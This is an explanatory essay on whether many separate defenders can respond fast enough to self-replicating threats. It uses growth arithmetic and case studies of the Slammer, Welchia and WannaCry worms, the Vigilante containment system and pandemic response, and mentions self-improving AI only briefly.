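# Can Many Separate Defenders Act Fast Enough? Response Time against Computer Worms, Pandemics and Self-Improving AI

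## How delay decides whether a growing threat can be stopped

Some threats grow by themselves. A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, and every machine it infects starts looking for others. A contagious pathogen spreads through people in much the same way. Self-improving AI, meaning AI that does AI research well enough to speed up its own development, may be another such threat. A response that would have been more than enough to stop any of these early on can be useless later. People disagree about whether many separate defenders can respond soon enough or only a single powerful one can.

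Decentralized defense is protection by many independent parties, none of which commands the others. Most defense against worms and outbreaks is already decentralized. Companies update their own computers, hospitals test their own patients, and governments decide whether to close their own borders. Supporters expect many defenders together to notice more than a central authority would, and they distrust central control. In *d/acc*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of Ethereum, argued for speeding up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power, partly because central authorities often cause the dangers in question.

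A single guardian is one authority or AI system with the power to find and stop threats everywhere. It resembles what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *What is a Singleton?* (2005), called a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, though a guardian's power could be limited to dealing with threats. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argued that warning of a catastrophe might come only hours or days ahead, too late to start building the means to prevent it. He also acknowledged that if a world government were captured, nobody outside it could put things right.

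A good part of this disagreement is about speed, and fairly simple arithmetic goes some way with it.

### The four stages of latency

Detection-to-response latency is the time from a threat's first appearance until enough protection is in place to stop its growth. In that time, defenders have to detect the threat, decide what to do about it, make a countermeasure such as a vaccine or a software fix, and get it to the people or machines at risk.

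How long each stage takes depends heavily on the countermeasure. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003) simulated how fast defenders would have to act to contain an internet worm. They counted the time to detect the worm, alert every participant and activate the defense. They included no separate time for making the countermeasure, because they had in mind filters that drop traffic from infected machines or traffic matching the worm's signature, and software could in principle write those rules without understanding the worm. A patch, which removes the flaw the worm exploits, takes longer, because people need days to design and test it, and installing it can take far longer still. The Code-Red worm of 2001 infected almost 360,000 computers in fourteen hours. It took sixteen days to remove the flaw from most of them, and thousands still had it six weeks later.

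Governments can take even longer to decide. According to Bostrom, international agreements are slow because it takes time to explain why they are needed, answer objections, negotiate terms and set up institutions. He thinks holdouts can stretch the process to decades.

Stages can overlap, as when a laboratory starts on a vaccine before anyone has decided to use it. When they follow one another, their durations add. A day saved in deciding then helps as much as a day saved in detecting, because the threat grows during both.

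### How long defenders can wait

The doubling time, T, is the time a growing threat takes to double in size. If a threat has size N₀ when the clock starts and T stays constant, its size after a time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T)

Let K be the largest size that defenders can still contain: the most patients the contact tracers can follow, say. The response comes in time only if N(t) is no larger than K. Setting N₀ × 2^(t/T) equal to K, dividing by N₀ and taking the logarithm to base 2 gives the longest tolerable delay:

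longest tolerable delay = T × log₂(K/N₀)

If defenders can contain a threat up to a thousand times its starting size, they have about ten doublings in which to act, since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024. Ten doublings take 85 seconds at a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the early pace of the Slammer worm of 2003. They take 30 days at a doubling time of 3 days, and 30 weeks at a doubling time of 3 weeks. *Efficiency of Covid-19 Mobile Contact Tracing Containment* (2020) reports a doubling time of about 3 days for early COVID-19 cases. The table gives the same calculation for larger capacities. All of these are illustrations with round numbers, not forecasts.

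| Doubling time | K/N₀ = 1,000 | K/N₀ = 10,000 | K/N₀ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 seconds | 85 seconds | 113 seconds | 169 seconds |
| 3 days | 30 days | 40 days | 60 days |
| 3 weeks | 30 weeks | 40 weeks | 60 weeks |

Raising defenders' capacity from a thousand to a million only doubles the time they have to respond. Slowing the threat does much more, because the tolerable delay is proportional to the threat's doubling time, T. The doubling time also largely determines what kind of response is possible. People can't convene a meeting in 85 seconds, but governments can at least try to negotiate in 30 weeks.

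K is the least certain number in the formula. Defenders rarely know it in advance, and for an AI system it is unclear what "size" should mean (perhaps the number of running copies or the speed of research).

### Where the formula breaks down

Exponential growth needs a steady supply of new victims. Moore and colleagues used the standard correction, in which the infected share i of the vulnerable population grows at the rate βi(1 − i), where β is the number of vulnerable machines each infected one reaches per unit of time. While i is tiny, the last factor is nearly 1 and growth is exponential. When half the vulnerable machines are infected, each infected machine finds new victims at half its original rate, and the growth curve bends into an S shape. This slowdown rarely helps defenders, because by the time victims are scarce the threat has already reached most of those it could.

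Very small outbreaks are also hard to predict, because chance dominates them. Many die out, while others spread unusually fast. In simulations by Moore and colleagues, a worm like Code-Red infected an average of 55% of vulnerable machines within four hours, but 80% in the worst 5% of runs. They designed for the bad runs because a defense built for the average outbreak will fail regularly.

The doubling time can also change. The 3-day figure for COVID-19 held from about the 5th to the 14th day after the epidemic took off, which is roughly three doublings, so the 30-day example, which assumes ten, extends it far beyond that period. Human responses usually lengthen the doubling time, but self-improving AI might shorten it. If a first doubling took 3 weeks and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, ten doublings would take under 20 weeks instead of 30. Geography can also invalidate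 the formula. Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues (2021) point out in *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* that a disease that passes mostly between neighbours may have no exponential phase at all.

### The reproduction number and critical coverage

In practice, growth stops only when enough possible victims have protection, although the discussion so far has treated the response as the moment it stops. How many is enough depends on the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of new victims each victim infects. A threat grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

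R and the doubling time are two ways of measuring the same growth. If each generation of infection takes a time G, then multiplying by R every G is the same as doubling every T, where T = G / log₂R. With R = 3 and a doubling time of 3 days, a generation lasts a little under 5 days. Real generations vary in length and overlap, which makes early growth faster than this formula suggests. Contreras, Dönges and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanics of Pandemics*, calculated that defenders who start three generations late face an outbreak 27 times larger if R is 3, but only 3.4 times larger if R is 1.5.

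Now suppose defenders fully protect a share p of possible victims, picked at random. A victim who would have infected R others now infects only R × (1 − p), because the rest are immune. The threat shrinks when R × (1 − p) is below 1, which rearranges to

p > 1 − 1/R

This threshold, the critical coverage, is two thirds when R = 3. At that coverage, two of the three people each patient would have infected are protected, so each patient infects only one other person on average. Any further coverage makes the outbreak shrink. Vegvari and colleagues give the same 67% for COVID-19, with R at about 3. If protection works only 90% of the time, defenders must cover 74% of the population. Lower coverage slows the threat but doesn't stop it. For example, protecting half the population lowers R from 3 to 1.5, so the outbreak keeps growing.

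The threshold assumes that everyone mixes equally, but some people have many more contacts than others. They catch a disease early and pass it to many, so their immunity does more to slow its spread. Vegvari and colleagues cite a toy model of COVID-19 in which uneven contacts lowered the herd immunity threshold to 43%. Another estimate was as low as 20% for some populations. Both figures are for immunity from infection, which reaches people with many contacts first. Vaccination can bring some of the same benefit, but only if vaccinators deliberately reach those people.

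For worms, by contrast, R can be very large. In the model that Moore and colleagues used, an infected computer never recovers, so it keeps infecting others for as long as any vulnerable ones remain. At R = 100, the critical coverage is 99%.

Coverage also depends on how quickly each case is isolated. *Consequences of delays and imperfect implementation of isolation in epidemic control* (Young, Ruschel and colleagues, 2019) models health workers who find and isolate a share p of infectious people, each one a time τ after becoming infectious. Patients infect others while they wait, and some recover before anyone finds them, so the effective coverage is p × e^(−γτ), where 1/γ is the average infectious period. Isolation stops the outbreak only if this exceeds the critical coverage, p_c = 1 − 1/R. The delay must therefore be shorter than a critical identification time of (1/γ) × ln(p/p_c). With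 the paper's values for Ebola in Sierra Leone in 2014, an R of 2.5 and an infectious period of 12 days, a system that found every patient would have about 6 days to isolate each one, and a system that found 80% would have 3.5 days. For smallpox, whose critical coverage is 79%, a system that found 80% would have about six hours.

Defenders can partly avoid this problem by hardening, which means putting protection in place before any threat is detected, for example by dividing a computer network into sealed segments or filtering indoor air. Because this protection is already in place, it adds nothing to the latency. If air filtering cuts transmission by 40% for the pathogen with R = 3 and a 3-day doubling time, R drops to 1.8. The further coverage needed falls from 67% to 44%, and the doubling time lengthens to about 5.6 days, so defenders who had 30 days would have about 56.

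### First detection and sufficient coverage

Decentralization affects detection and coverage differently, because detection requires only one observer to succeed. If each of several independent observers has a 5% chance of spotting a new threat in its first week, a single observer will probably miss it, but the chance that at least one sees it is 64% with twenty observers and 92% with fifty.

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Quantitatively assessing early detection strategies for mitigating COVID-19 and future pandemics*, calculated how much earlier wider monitoring detects an outbreak. The expected number of cases at detection is roughly d × R^g / p, where d is the number of positive tests that triggers the alarm, g is the delay from infection to detection in generations, and p is here the share of cases that the system tests. For example, with d = 5, R = 3, a delay of two generations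 and one case in twenty tested, the alarm comes at about 900 cases. Doubling the share tested lowers this to 450, which saves one doubling time. Cutting the delay by one generation instead lowers it to 300.

The gains from better monitoring can be modest. Liu and colleagues estimated that systematic testing of hospital patients in Wuhan would have detected COVID-19 about three days sooner, at about 2,300 cases instead of 3,400. They stress that early detection helps only if a coordinated response follows.

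More observers also raise more false alarms. If each has a 1% chance of a false alarm in any week, fifty of them produce at least one in about 40% of weeks. Somebody then has to work out which alarms to believe, which can use up the time saved by faster detection. The arithmetic also assumes that the observers are independent. Fifty hospitals that all use a test that can't detect the new virus give no more warning than one such hospital.

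Adding defenders speeds up the first response but not broad coverage. Suppose 100 defenders each guard an equal share of the possible victims and act after random delays averaging ten days, with many quick and a few very slow (an exponential distribution). The first acts within about two and a half hours. The 67th, who brings coverage to the two-thirds needed to stop a threat with R = 3, acts after about 11 days, and a threat that doubles every 3 days could grow up to thirteenfold in that time. With 1,000 defenders, the first acts within a quarter of an hour, but reaching two-thirds coverage still takes 11 days. A threat with R = 10 requires 90% coverage, which takes 23 days. The response time therefore depends on the slower defenders, though not necessarily the very slowest, since at R = 3 the threat would shrink even if the last third never acted.

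*System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004), by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes systems whose reliability depends on the best single effort (best shot), the sum of everyone's efforts (total effort) or the weakest effort (weakest link). First detection is close to a best-shot problem. Coverage is a total-effort problem that becomes a weakest-link problem as R rises. Varian worried that people shirk when others share the benefit of their work, and *Applying Public Health Systematic Approaches to Cybersecurity* (Dykstra and Yurcik, 2026) describes the same problem in computer security. A firm that secures its machines also protects strangers who pay it nothing, so firms spend too little. Some defenders are therefore slow because they gain too little from being fast, and better tools may not change that.

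A single guardian would have one response time instead of this spread. If it could act everywhere within five days, it would easily beat the 100 defenders at R = 3, and by a wider margin at R = 10. But it would rely on one observer's judgment, so if it missed or misread the threat, there would be no other defenders to respond.

There are also options between relying on every defender and relying on one. Moore and colleagues compared different groups of networks filtering out a worm like Code-Red two hours after it appeared. When 75% of customer networks took part, the worm could still reach more than a quarter of vulnerable machines within a day. When only the forty best-connected internet providers did, it stayed below 5%, because those providers carry other people's traffic and sit on about 98% of the paths between vulnerable machines. The forty providers are still many separate defenders,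 with none in command of the rest. Filtering by providers failed against a worm that probed for victims ten times as fast. Even with a hundred providers taking part, that worm could reach 18% of machines however quickly they reacted, because it found the few paths they did not cover.

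## The Slammer worm of 2003 and automatic containment

Slammer, also called Sapphire, was the fastest computer worm seen when it appeared. It began spreading slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, half past midnight in New York, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software SQL Server and its smaller desktop version. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. They counted 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, but the true number was probably higher because bugs in the worm's random-number generator kept many copies from ever contacting the monitored addresses.

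The worm did its damage through the volume of traffic it generated, as it carried no destructive code. Airlines cancelled flights, some of Bank of America's cash machines stopped working, and the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, lost the use of its data-entry terminals.

Code-Red, the worm of 2001, had spread much more slowly than Slammer because it opened a connection to each address it tried and waited for an answer, so infected machines were idle most of the time. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte message and needed no answer, so each infected machine could send out copies as fast as its internet connection allowed, about 4,000 probes (attempts to infect one address) per second on average. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimated that the infected population doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Code-Red's took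 about 37 minutes to double.

A patch already existed when Slammer spread. The security researcher David Litchfield had found the flaw in July 2002, and Microsoft had released the patch before the flaw became public. About six months later, at least 75,000 machines were still unpatched.

Many sites were filtering out the worm's traffic within an hour, which was quick by ordinary standards. Slammer was unusually easy to filter, because its messages were easy to recognise and went to a port (a numbered channel for one kind of traffic) that few essential services used. But even the earliest filters came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved congestion without protecting anyone from infection. Moore and colleagues write that if the worm had gone quiet after ten minutes, defenders would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might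 never have found many of the infected machines.

Defenders could have detected the worm quickly. The team monitored about one in 16,000 internet addresses, all of them unused, so nobody had a reason to send anything to them. At 4,000 probes per second, a single infected machine would hit one of these addresses within about four seconds on average, although the worm's bugs meant that some copies never would. People spent the rest of the hour noticing the traffic, working out what it was and changing the settings on their equipment.

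### Fitting the logistic model

The logistic model from the previous section gives a fair account of Slammer's first minutes. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, derived it for Code-Red. With β again the number of vulnerable machines that each infected one reaches per unit of time, the infected share i at time t is

i(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(t − h)))

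where h is the time at which the worm has reached half of the vulnerable machines.

There are two ways to get β for Slammer, and they roughly agree. While i is small, the doubling time is ln 2 / β, so a doubling time of 8.5 seconds means that β is about 4.9 per minute. Alternatively, a machine that sends r probes per second to random addresses finds vulnerable machines at the rate β = rN/2³², where N is the number of vulnerable machines and 2³², about 4.3 billion, is the number of addresses. With r = 4,000 and N = 75,000, β is about 4.2 per minute. (The team's own estimate was 7 per minute, give or take 1. In this model that would mean doubling every 6 seconds. Their figure of 8.5 seconds seems to treat one new victim per machine as one doubling, which leaves out the victims that new victims find in the meantime.)

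With β at 4.9 per minute, the worm would spread from one infected machine to half of the vulnerable machines in about 2 minutes 18 seconds (h), and to 90% some 27 seconds later. Keeping it to 1% would have required a complete response within about 81 seconds, by the formula for the longest tolerable delay.

Slammer followed the model closely at first, and then its growth slowed abruptly. Its traffic peaked after about three minutes at 55 million probes per second, less than a fifth of what 75,000 machines would have sent at 4,000 each. By then infected machines were competing for the same bandwidth and some networks had failed under the load, and this congestion slowed the worm more than any defender did.

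Because β is proportional to N, patching a machine in advance also slows the worm's spread to the others. Staniford and colleagues found that Code-Red's β was about 1.8 per hour when the worm broke out on 19 July 2001 and about 0.7 per hour when it revived on 1 August. They concluded that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable servers in between. This slowing would have helped much less against Slammer. If owners had patched nine out of ten of the 75,000 machines, the worm would have doubled every 85 seconds and still reached half of the remaining machines in about 18 minutes.

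Another kind of hardening limits how many new addresses a machine may contact in a given time. In *Internet Quarantine*, Moore and colleagues reported that such a limit on every machine could slow a worm by up to a factor of ten without much effect on legitimate traffic. A tenfold slowdown would have given defenders about 23 minutes before Slammer infected half of the vulnerable machines. Most of them needed longer, but an automatic defense could do a great deal in that time.

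### How soon and how widely filtering must start

Staniford and colleagues published their paper in August 2002, five months before Slammer. They predicted that better-designed worms could infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour, and that an extreme version could do it in tens of seconds, too fast for any response involving people. Slammer confirmed their main point, even though the researchers who analyzed it rated its author's programming skill as decent but unremarkable.

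*Internet Quarantine* simulated two kinds of automatic filter against a worm like Code-Red, with each infected machine sending 10 probes per second. The simulations made the generous assumption that every network had the filter and learned of each detection at the same moment. A filter that blocks all traffic from addresses known to be infected contained the worm to under 1% of vulnerable machines if it reacted in less than 20 minutes. A filter that blocks any message matching the worm's content achieved the same with a reaction time of up to two hours. The address filter has to react faster because its list is always out of date, and each newly infected machine can attack freely until its address is added, whereas one description of the worm's content covers every copy.

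For a worm sending 100 probes per second, address lists had to start within 3 minutes and content filters within 18 minutes, and even then the infection reached about 10%. At 1,000 probes per second, content filters had to start within 2 minutes. Slammer had fewer possible victims than the simulated worms but probed far faster, and its β corresponds to about 830 probes per second in the simulated population. Filters on every network would therefore have had to start about two minutes after the worm's release, in the middle of the American night.

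Universal filtering would be hard to achieve, and the same simulations showed that a fast worm can spread through small gaps in coverage. As the previous section described, the forty best-connected internet providers could contain Code-Red with filters that started after two hours. Ten providers covered 88% of the paths between vulnerable machines and twenty covered 95%, which was enough to keep the worm to a minority of those machines. Filters at half of all customer networks, more than 5,000, did much worse than filters at a hundred large providers. But once a worm sent 60 probes per second, it infected 10% of vulnerable machines within a day even if the hundred providers reacted instantly, because it spread through the few paths they did not cover. Slammer sent probes more than ten times as fast. The simulations leave out congestion, which would have helped the defenders somewhat, but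 they suggest that large providers alone could not have stopped Slammer, however fast they reacted.

This result is a problem for both sides of the dispute over central control. Providers would have to coordinate closely, but Moore and colleagues judged that there was not enough trust or coordination for a central authority to write security updates and install them automatically across hundreds of thousands of organizations.

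As a partial answer, Staniford and colleagues proposed a public body modelled on the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2002, people identified new worms mostly through informal discussion on a few mailing lists, which took hours at best, and an attacker could disable the lists. The proposed centre would run sensors across the internet and software agents that could block or isolate a worm. They wanted it to gather reports through decentralized channels and to have strong links between countries, partly because a worm released at night in the US would get faster attention in Europe or Asia. They left the hardest questions open: who controls the agents, whose networks have to host them, and who pays when an agent blocks the wrong traffic.

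### How Vigilante works

In *Vigilante*, Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) tried to remove the need for such an authority, at least for the response itself. Their system, built at the University of Cambridge and Microsoft Research, lets ordinary machines detect a worm and warn one another without having to trust each other.

Detection starts with decoys, which can be machines that run a database server they have no use for. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact such a server, so almost anything that arrives is suspect. Close inspection takes more computing power than a busy server can spare, so it is done on machines with spare capacity. The detection software marks all data that comes in from the network and follows it through the program. If the program is about to run that data as instructions, the software stops it and raises an alarm. Another method blocks the machine from running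 anything stored in memory meant for data, which is faster but catches fewer attacks.

The detector then produces what Costa and colleagues call a self-certifying alert. The alert identifies the vulnerable program, includes the recorded messages that set off the alarm and specifies how to test them. The detector runs this test itself before sending the alert, to filter out false alarms.

Any machine that receives the alert runs the same test in a virtual machine it keeps ready, an isolated simulated computer with a copy of the program set up exactly like the real one. The machine replaces the part of the messages that would hand control to an attacker with a harmless signal, then replays the messages there. If the signal goes off, this machine's program has the flaw, no matter who sent the alert. If it doesn't, the machine discards the alert. Either way, it then discards the virtual machine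 and starts a fresh one.

Alerts travel through an overlay, a network of links that the participants maintain on top of the internet. Each machine that confirms an alert passes it to all its neighbours, so the alert moves along many routes at once and crosses a network of half a million machines in about five steps.

Finally, each vulnerable machine builds its own protection. It pauses the program, replays the messages again and records the conditions that trigger the flaw. It uses those conditions to generate a filter that drops matching messages before they reach the program, and the program resumes without a restart. Since the filter checks for the conditions that trigger the flaw, it also stops many altered versions of the worm.

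The prototype ran on Windows, and Costa and colleagues tested it with the real worms Slammer, Code-Red and Blaster. Blaster spread through a Windows flaw in August 2003. For the third row of the table, they linked five computers in a chain, with a detector at one end, a vulnerable machine at the other and three relays between them.

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code-Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector produces an alert | 18 ms | 206 ms | 2,667 ms |
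| One machine checks the alert | 10 ms | 18 ms | 75 ms |
| Worm reaches the detector until the vulnerable machine has checked the alert | 79 ms | 305 ms | 3,044 ms |
| Vulnerable machine builds its filter | 24 ms | 273 ms | 3,402 ms |

A machine can pause the threatened program as soon as it has checked the alert, so the third row shows the time that matters most. For Slammer, that time is less than a hundredth of the worm's doubling time.

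A test on five computers in a laboratory shows little about how a worm would spread across the internet, so the team also simulated 500,000 machines, using the measured times and a model of the packet loss during the real Slammer outbreak. When one in a thousand of the susceptible machines was a detector, all three worms infected less than 5% of the vulnerable ones. An alert reached almost all of the vulnerable machines about 2.5 seconds after the worm first contacted a detector.

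A rough calculation shows why so few detectors were enough. If one in a thousand of Slammer's 75,000 susceptible machines is a detector, there are 75 detectors. A worm that picks victims at random will on average find about 1,000 machines, or 1.3% of the total, before it reaches a detector. During the 2.5 seconds that the alert takes to spread, the number of infected machines grows by about a third, to a little under 2% of the total. This is the best-shot kind of detection from the previous section, in which one successful observer is enough. Vigilante is unusual because broad coverage follows within seconds. Waiting for thousands of owners to each decide to act is the slow and uneven part of a response, and Vigilante replaces it with software that every owner installed beforehand.

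The simulation therefore assumes that the owners of all vulnerable machines have joined the system. If only half had joined, their machines would still be safe, but the worm would keep infecting the others and clogging the networks they all share.

Even with full membership, containment became weaker and less predictable when the simulated worm was eight times as fast as Slammer (doubling about every second), when it started from 10,000 infected machines, or when checking an alert took a full second. The worms that Staniford and colleagues thought could finish spreading in tens of seconds would fall in or near the range where containment weakened, and Costa and colleagues left them for later study.

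### False alarms and attacks on the alert system

An automatic defense that blocks legitimate traffic can cause the outage it is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues expected that nobody would deploy such a system widely unless false alarms were negligible. They thought filters based only on network traffic could not guarantee this, because such filters contain no information about the software flaw the worm exploits. Some earlier designs block any machine that appears to contact unusually many addresses, so an attacker can get an innocent machine blocked by forging its address as the sender.

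Vigilante's test removes most of this problem, since passing it shows that the flaw exists, but the filter needs separate safeguards. A narrow filter blocks only messages that meet every condition that led to the flaw, and any such message could have exploited the program in the state it was in when the machine built the filter. A broader filter catches more variants but might also catch harmless messages, so the machine inspects anything that matches only the broad filter slowly and in detail before rejecting it. In load tests, filtering and intercepting traffic used at most about 2% of processor time.

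Avoiding false alarms means that some real attacks go unnoticed. Some exploits succeed only if events inside a program happen in a particular order, and replaying the messages might not reproduce that order. Machines would then reject a valid alert. The broad filters for Blaster and Code-Red also missed some possible variants. Worms can also spread without the kind of software flaw that Vigilante tests for. Staniford and colleagues listed five ways the Nimda worm of 2001 spread, including email attachments and shared network folders.

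Attackers could also go after the alert network. Infected machines might refuse to pass alerts on, but this does little harm because alerts travel by many parallel routes. They might also flood their neighbours with bogus alerts to keep them busy checking, so each machine limits how many alerts it will check from any one neighbour and forwards only those that pass. In the simulations, which left out that limit and had every infected machine sending fake alerts continuously, one detector per thousand susceptible machines still kept the infection below 5%.

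Some of the defenses need a degree of central control. Vigilante requires every participant to hold a certificate from a trusted authority, so that an attacker cannot join under thousands of false identities. Costa and colleagues also preferred to route alerts through a small set of well-connected relays that do not run the vulnerable programs directly. In their simulation, 1,000 of the 500,000 machines were relays. They suggested that a company with servers around the world could run something similar. The authority decides who may take part, but neither it nor the relays can order a machine to block anything. If an attacker captured the authority or enough of the relays, alerts might not get through.

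Another drawback is that an alert must contain a working demonstration of the flaw to be checkable, so everyone who receives it also receives the means of attack. This reveals little when a worm is already spreading. But if a detector caught a single careful intruder, the alert would publicize a flaw that machines outside the system could not yet defend against.

### Why such systems did not spread

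The trade publication eWeek reported that Microsoft Research showed a prototype of Vigilante at its annual TechFest event, but neither Vigilante nor similar systems came into general use. Explaining why requires some inference, though several obstacles are clear from the designs.

Owners have little incentive to take part. A detector's owner has to run a virtual machine and decoy programs, and nearly all the benefit goes to strangers. This is a mild form of the free-riding problem that Varian described, since the system needs only one machine in a thousand to be a detector. Getting owners to join is harder than getting detectors, because every vulnerable machine has to run the checking software all the time to guard against an event that might come once in several years. In the prototype, that software took about 84 megabytes of memory.

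Responsibility was as unclear as in the proposal for a national centre. Vigilante pauses a working program because of a message from an unknown sender. The pause lasted only milliseconds for the database server and a few seconds for the web server that Code-Red attacked, but a hospital or bank would want to know who is responsible if the pause goes wrong, and no one in a network without a commander has an obvious duty to answer for it.

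Simpler measures also reduced the need for automatic containment. Of the two detection methods, operating systems built in the one that took less computation, which was to refuse to run code from memory meant for data. This hardening protects a computer without its owner having to join a shared defense.

### Welchia

In August 2003, seven months after Slammer, somebody released an automatic defense onto the internet without asking anyone. Microsoft had published a patch for a serious Windows flaw on 16 July, and the Blaster worm began to exploit that flaw on 11 August. The defense, a worm called Welchia or Nachi, appeared a week later. In *Campus Identifies "Nachi" (aka "Welchia") Internet Worm*, UC Davis warned staff and students that the new worm entered through the same flaw and would try to remove Blaster and then install Microsoft's patch. It would reportedly delete itself on 1 January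 2004.

In principle, this is a decentralized response that spreads as fast as the threat, but it flooded networks with traffic as it searched for machines to fix. The UC Davis notice lists random restarts among the symptoms. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* reports that a company's network could also go down when many of its computers downloaded the patch at once.

The US Navy had one of the worst experiences with Welchia. The worm struck the Navy Marine Corps Intranet at 3:05 in the afternoon, and the Navy announced the next afternoon that it had contained it, according to Route Fifty's *Navy fences in Welchia worm* (2003). In between, Welchia slowed web services on 50,000 computers almost to a standstill, as Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported. The network had about 97,000 users. Weaver (2003), who had helped to analyse Slammer, passed on a press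 report that three quarters of the network was unusable and called the episode the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

Welchia lacked most of the safeguards that Vigilante's designers later built in. It changed machines without their owners' consent, and nothing limited the traffic it produced. Vigilante's alerts for the three test worms were each under 4 kilobytes, and every machine makes its own filter, so there is no large download to congest a network. Vigilante also leaves the program it protects unaltered, so an owner can discard the filter later. A fault in the checking software could still cause harm, because it would be present on every member machine, and using varied detectors would not help.

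The Navy ran the opposite risk by waiting to patch. It had received the patch about a month before Welchia arrived but was still testing it, because earlier patches had caused problems. Such caution is reasonable, since a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed millions of Windows computers in 2024. Captain Chris Christopher, a deputy director of the network, said of caution that "usually, it rewards you; sometimes it penalizes you." He wished the Navy had pushed the patch out two days earlier. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out, but it worked by recognising particular worms, and the supplier had no update for Welchia until that Monday night, after thousands of machines were infected. The patch would have closed the flaw that both worms used, although Welchia could also get in through a second flaw, in Microsoft's web server software, which needed a different patch.

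## WannaCry and the time it takes to install patches

On Friday 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting the files on Windows computers and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It got in through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between machines. Microsoft had released a patch 59 days earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. That delay was about twice as long as the month the Navy had spent testing its patch when Welchia arrived nearly fourteen years before. According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

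### From the patch to the kill switch

Microsoft published the patch on 14 March. On 14 April, as Quartz recounted, a group called the Shadow Brokers released a large set of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One of them, EternalBlue, exploited the flaw that the patch fixed. Anyone could then download a working attack instead of having to work out the flaw by studying the patch. Within four weeks, somebody had added EternalBlue to an existing ransomware program.

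NHS Digital, which ran the national computer systems of the National Health Service (NHS) in England, sent alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking hospital trusts to install the patch. Each of the 236 trusts was responsible for its own computers, and NHS Digital could not order them to act. The Department of Health had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the alerts. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

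Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who writes as MalwareTech, stopped the worm while on a week's holiday from his job at Kryptos Logic. The times below come from the National Audit Office and his own account, *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017).

| UK time, 12 May 2017 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 9 am | WannaCry starts to spread |
| Late morning | The first NHS trusts report problems |
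| 1:06 pm | NHS England's emergency team first hears of the attack |
| About 2:30 pm | Hutchins returns from lunch and soon afterwards registers a web address used by the worm |
| 4:00 pm | NHS England declares a major incident |
| About 6:30 pm | Hutchins learns what the address does |
| 6:45 pm | NHS England decides that it will lead the response |

A fellow researcher had sent Hutchins a copy of the worm. He ran it on an isolated machine, saw that it tried to contact a web address nobody owned, and registered the address himself. He did this routinely, because malware often uses such addresses to receive commands, and whoever owns one can count the infected machines. This address turned out to be a kill switch. Each copy of the worm tried to reach it before doing anything else, and shut down if it got an answer.

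Hutchins learned only in the evening that registering the address had kept the worm from encrypting files. A colleague had first told him that the registration had set off the encryption, so he ran the worm once with the address reachable and once with it blocked. The worm encrypted his test files only when the address was blocked.

By the time he registered the address, the worm had been spreading for about six hours. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017) estimated that it had encrypted a few hundred thousand machines. If it had started from one machine and reached 300,000 in six hours, it would have doubled every 20 minutes, faster than Code-Red. At that pace, it would have infected about 20 million machines after another two hours, unless it had run short of victims first. It probably started from many machines, which would make the true doubling time longer.

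### What luck did and what defenders did

Defenders were lucky in how the worm was designed. Hutchins believes its makers added the check to frustrate researchers. Some analysis tools answer every web request, so a reply from an address that doesn't exist suggests that the worm is running inside one. But the makers used a single fixed address and left it for anyone to register. Hutchins warned the next day that they could remove the check and try again. New versions did appear, but they kept the check and only changed the address, and researchers registered the new addresses before these versions spread far.

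Defenders deserve credit for the rest. Hutchins had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year and already had servers ready to receive traffic from infected machines. He noticed the outbreak on a platform where British organizations shared reports of attacks, because hospitals all over the country were reporting trouble at once. His team then had to keep the address online, or the worm would have started working again. Attackers flooded the address with traffic over the following days, some of it from the same network of hijacked devices that had knocked major websites offline in 2016.

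Nobody had to authorize any of this, and it was over before NHS England had settled who was in charge. In that sense it was a success for independent defenders, since one good observer was enough. Its reach, however, came from the worm's design. Every copy checked the same address, so one person's action affected every newly infected machine in the world at once. Defenders normally have to change machines one by one to get that coverage.

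The kill switch also left the flaw in place. Kryptos Logic, Hutchins's employer, estimated from visits to the kill switch's address that the worm got into another two to three million systems in the next two weeks without encrypting them. That estimate is indirect, but there is independent evidence that many machines stayed vulnerable. Mackenzie found in *WannaCry Aftershock* that the worm was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years later.

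In the NHS, WannaCry locked staff at 34 trusts and 595 general practices out of their devices. Another 46 trusts were not infected but still suffered disruption, some because they had shut down their own systems when no central advice came. NHS England estimated that about 19,000 appointments were lost. All the infected organizations were running unpatched or unsupported versions of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch had been available since March. Windows 7 was also the most commonly affected version elsewhere. Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack* reports that Kaspersky, an antivirus company, found that 98% of affected computers ran Windows 7 and fewer than 0.1% ran the much older Windows XP.

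The National Audit Office noted that trusts, whether or not they had patched, could also have protected themselves by managing the firewalls between their networks and the internet. This is hardening in the sense used earlier, and it would have worked even if Microsoft had not known about the flaw.

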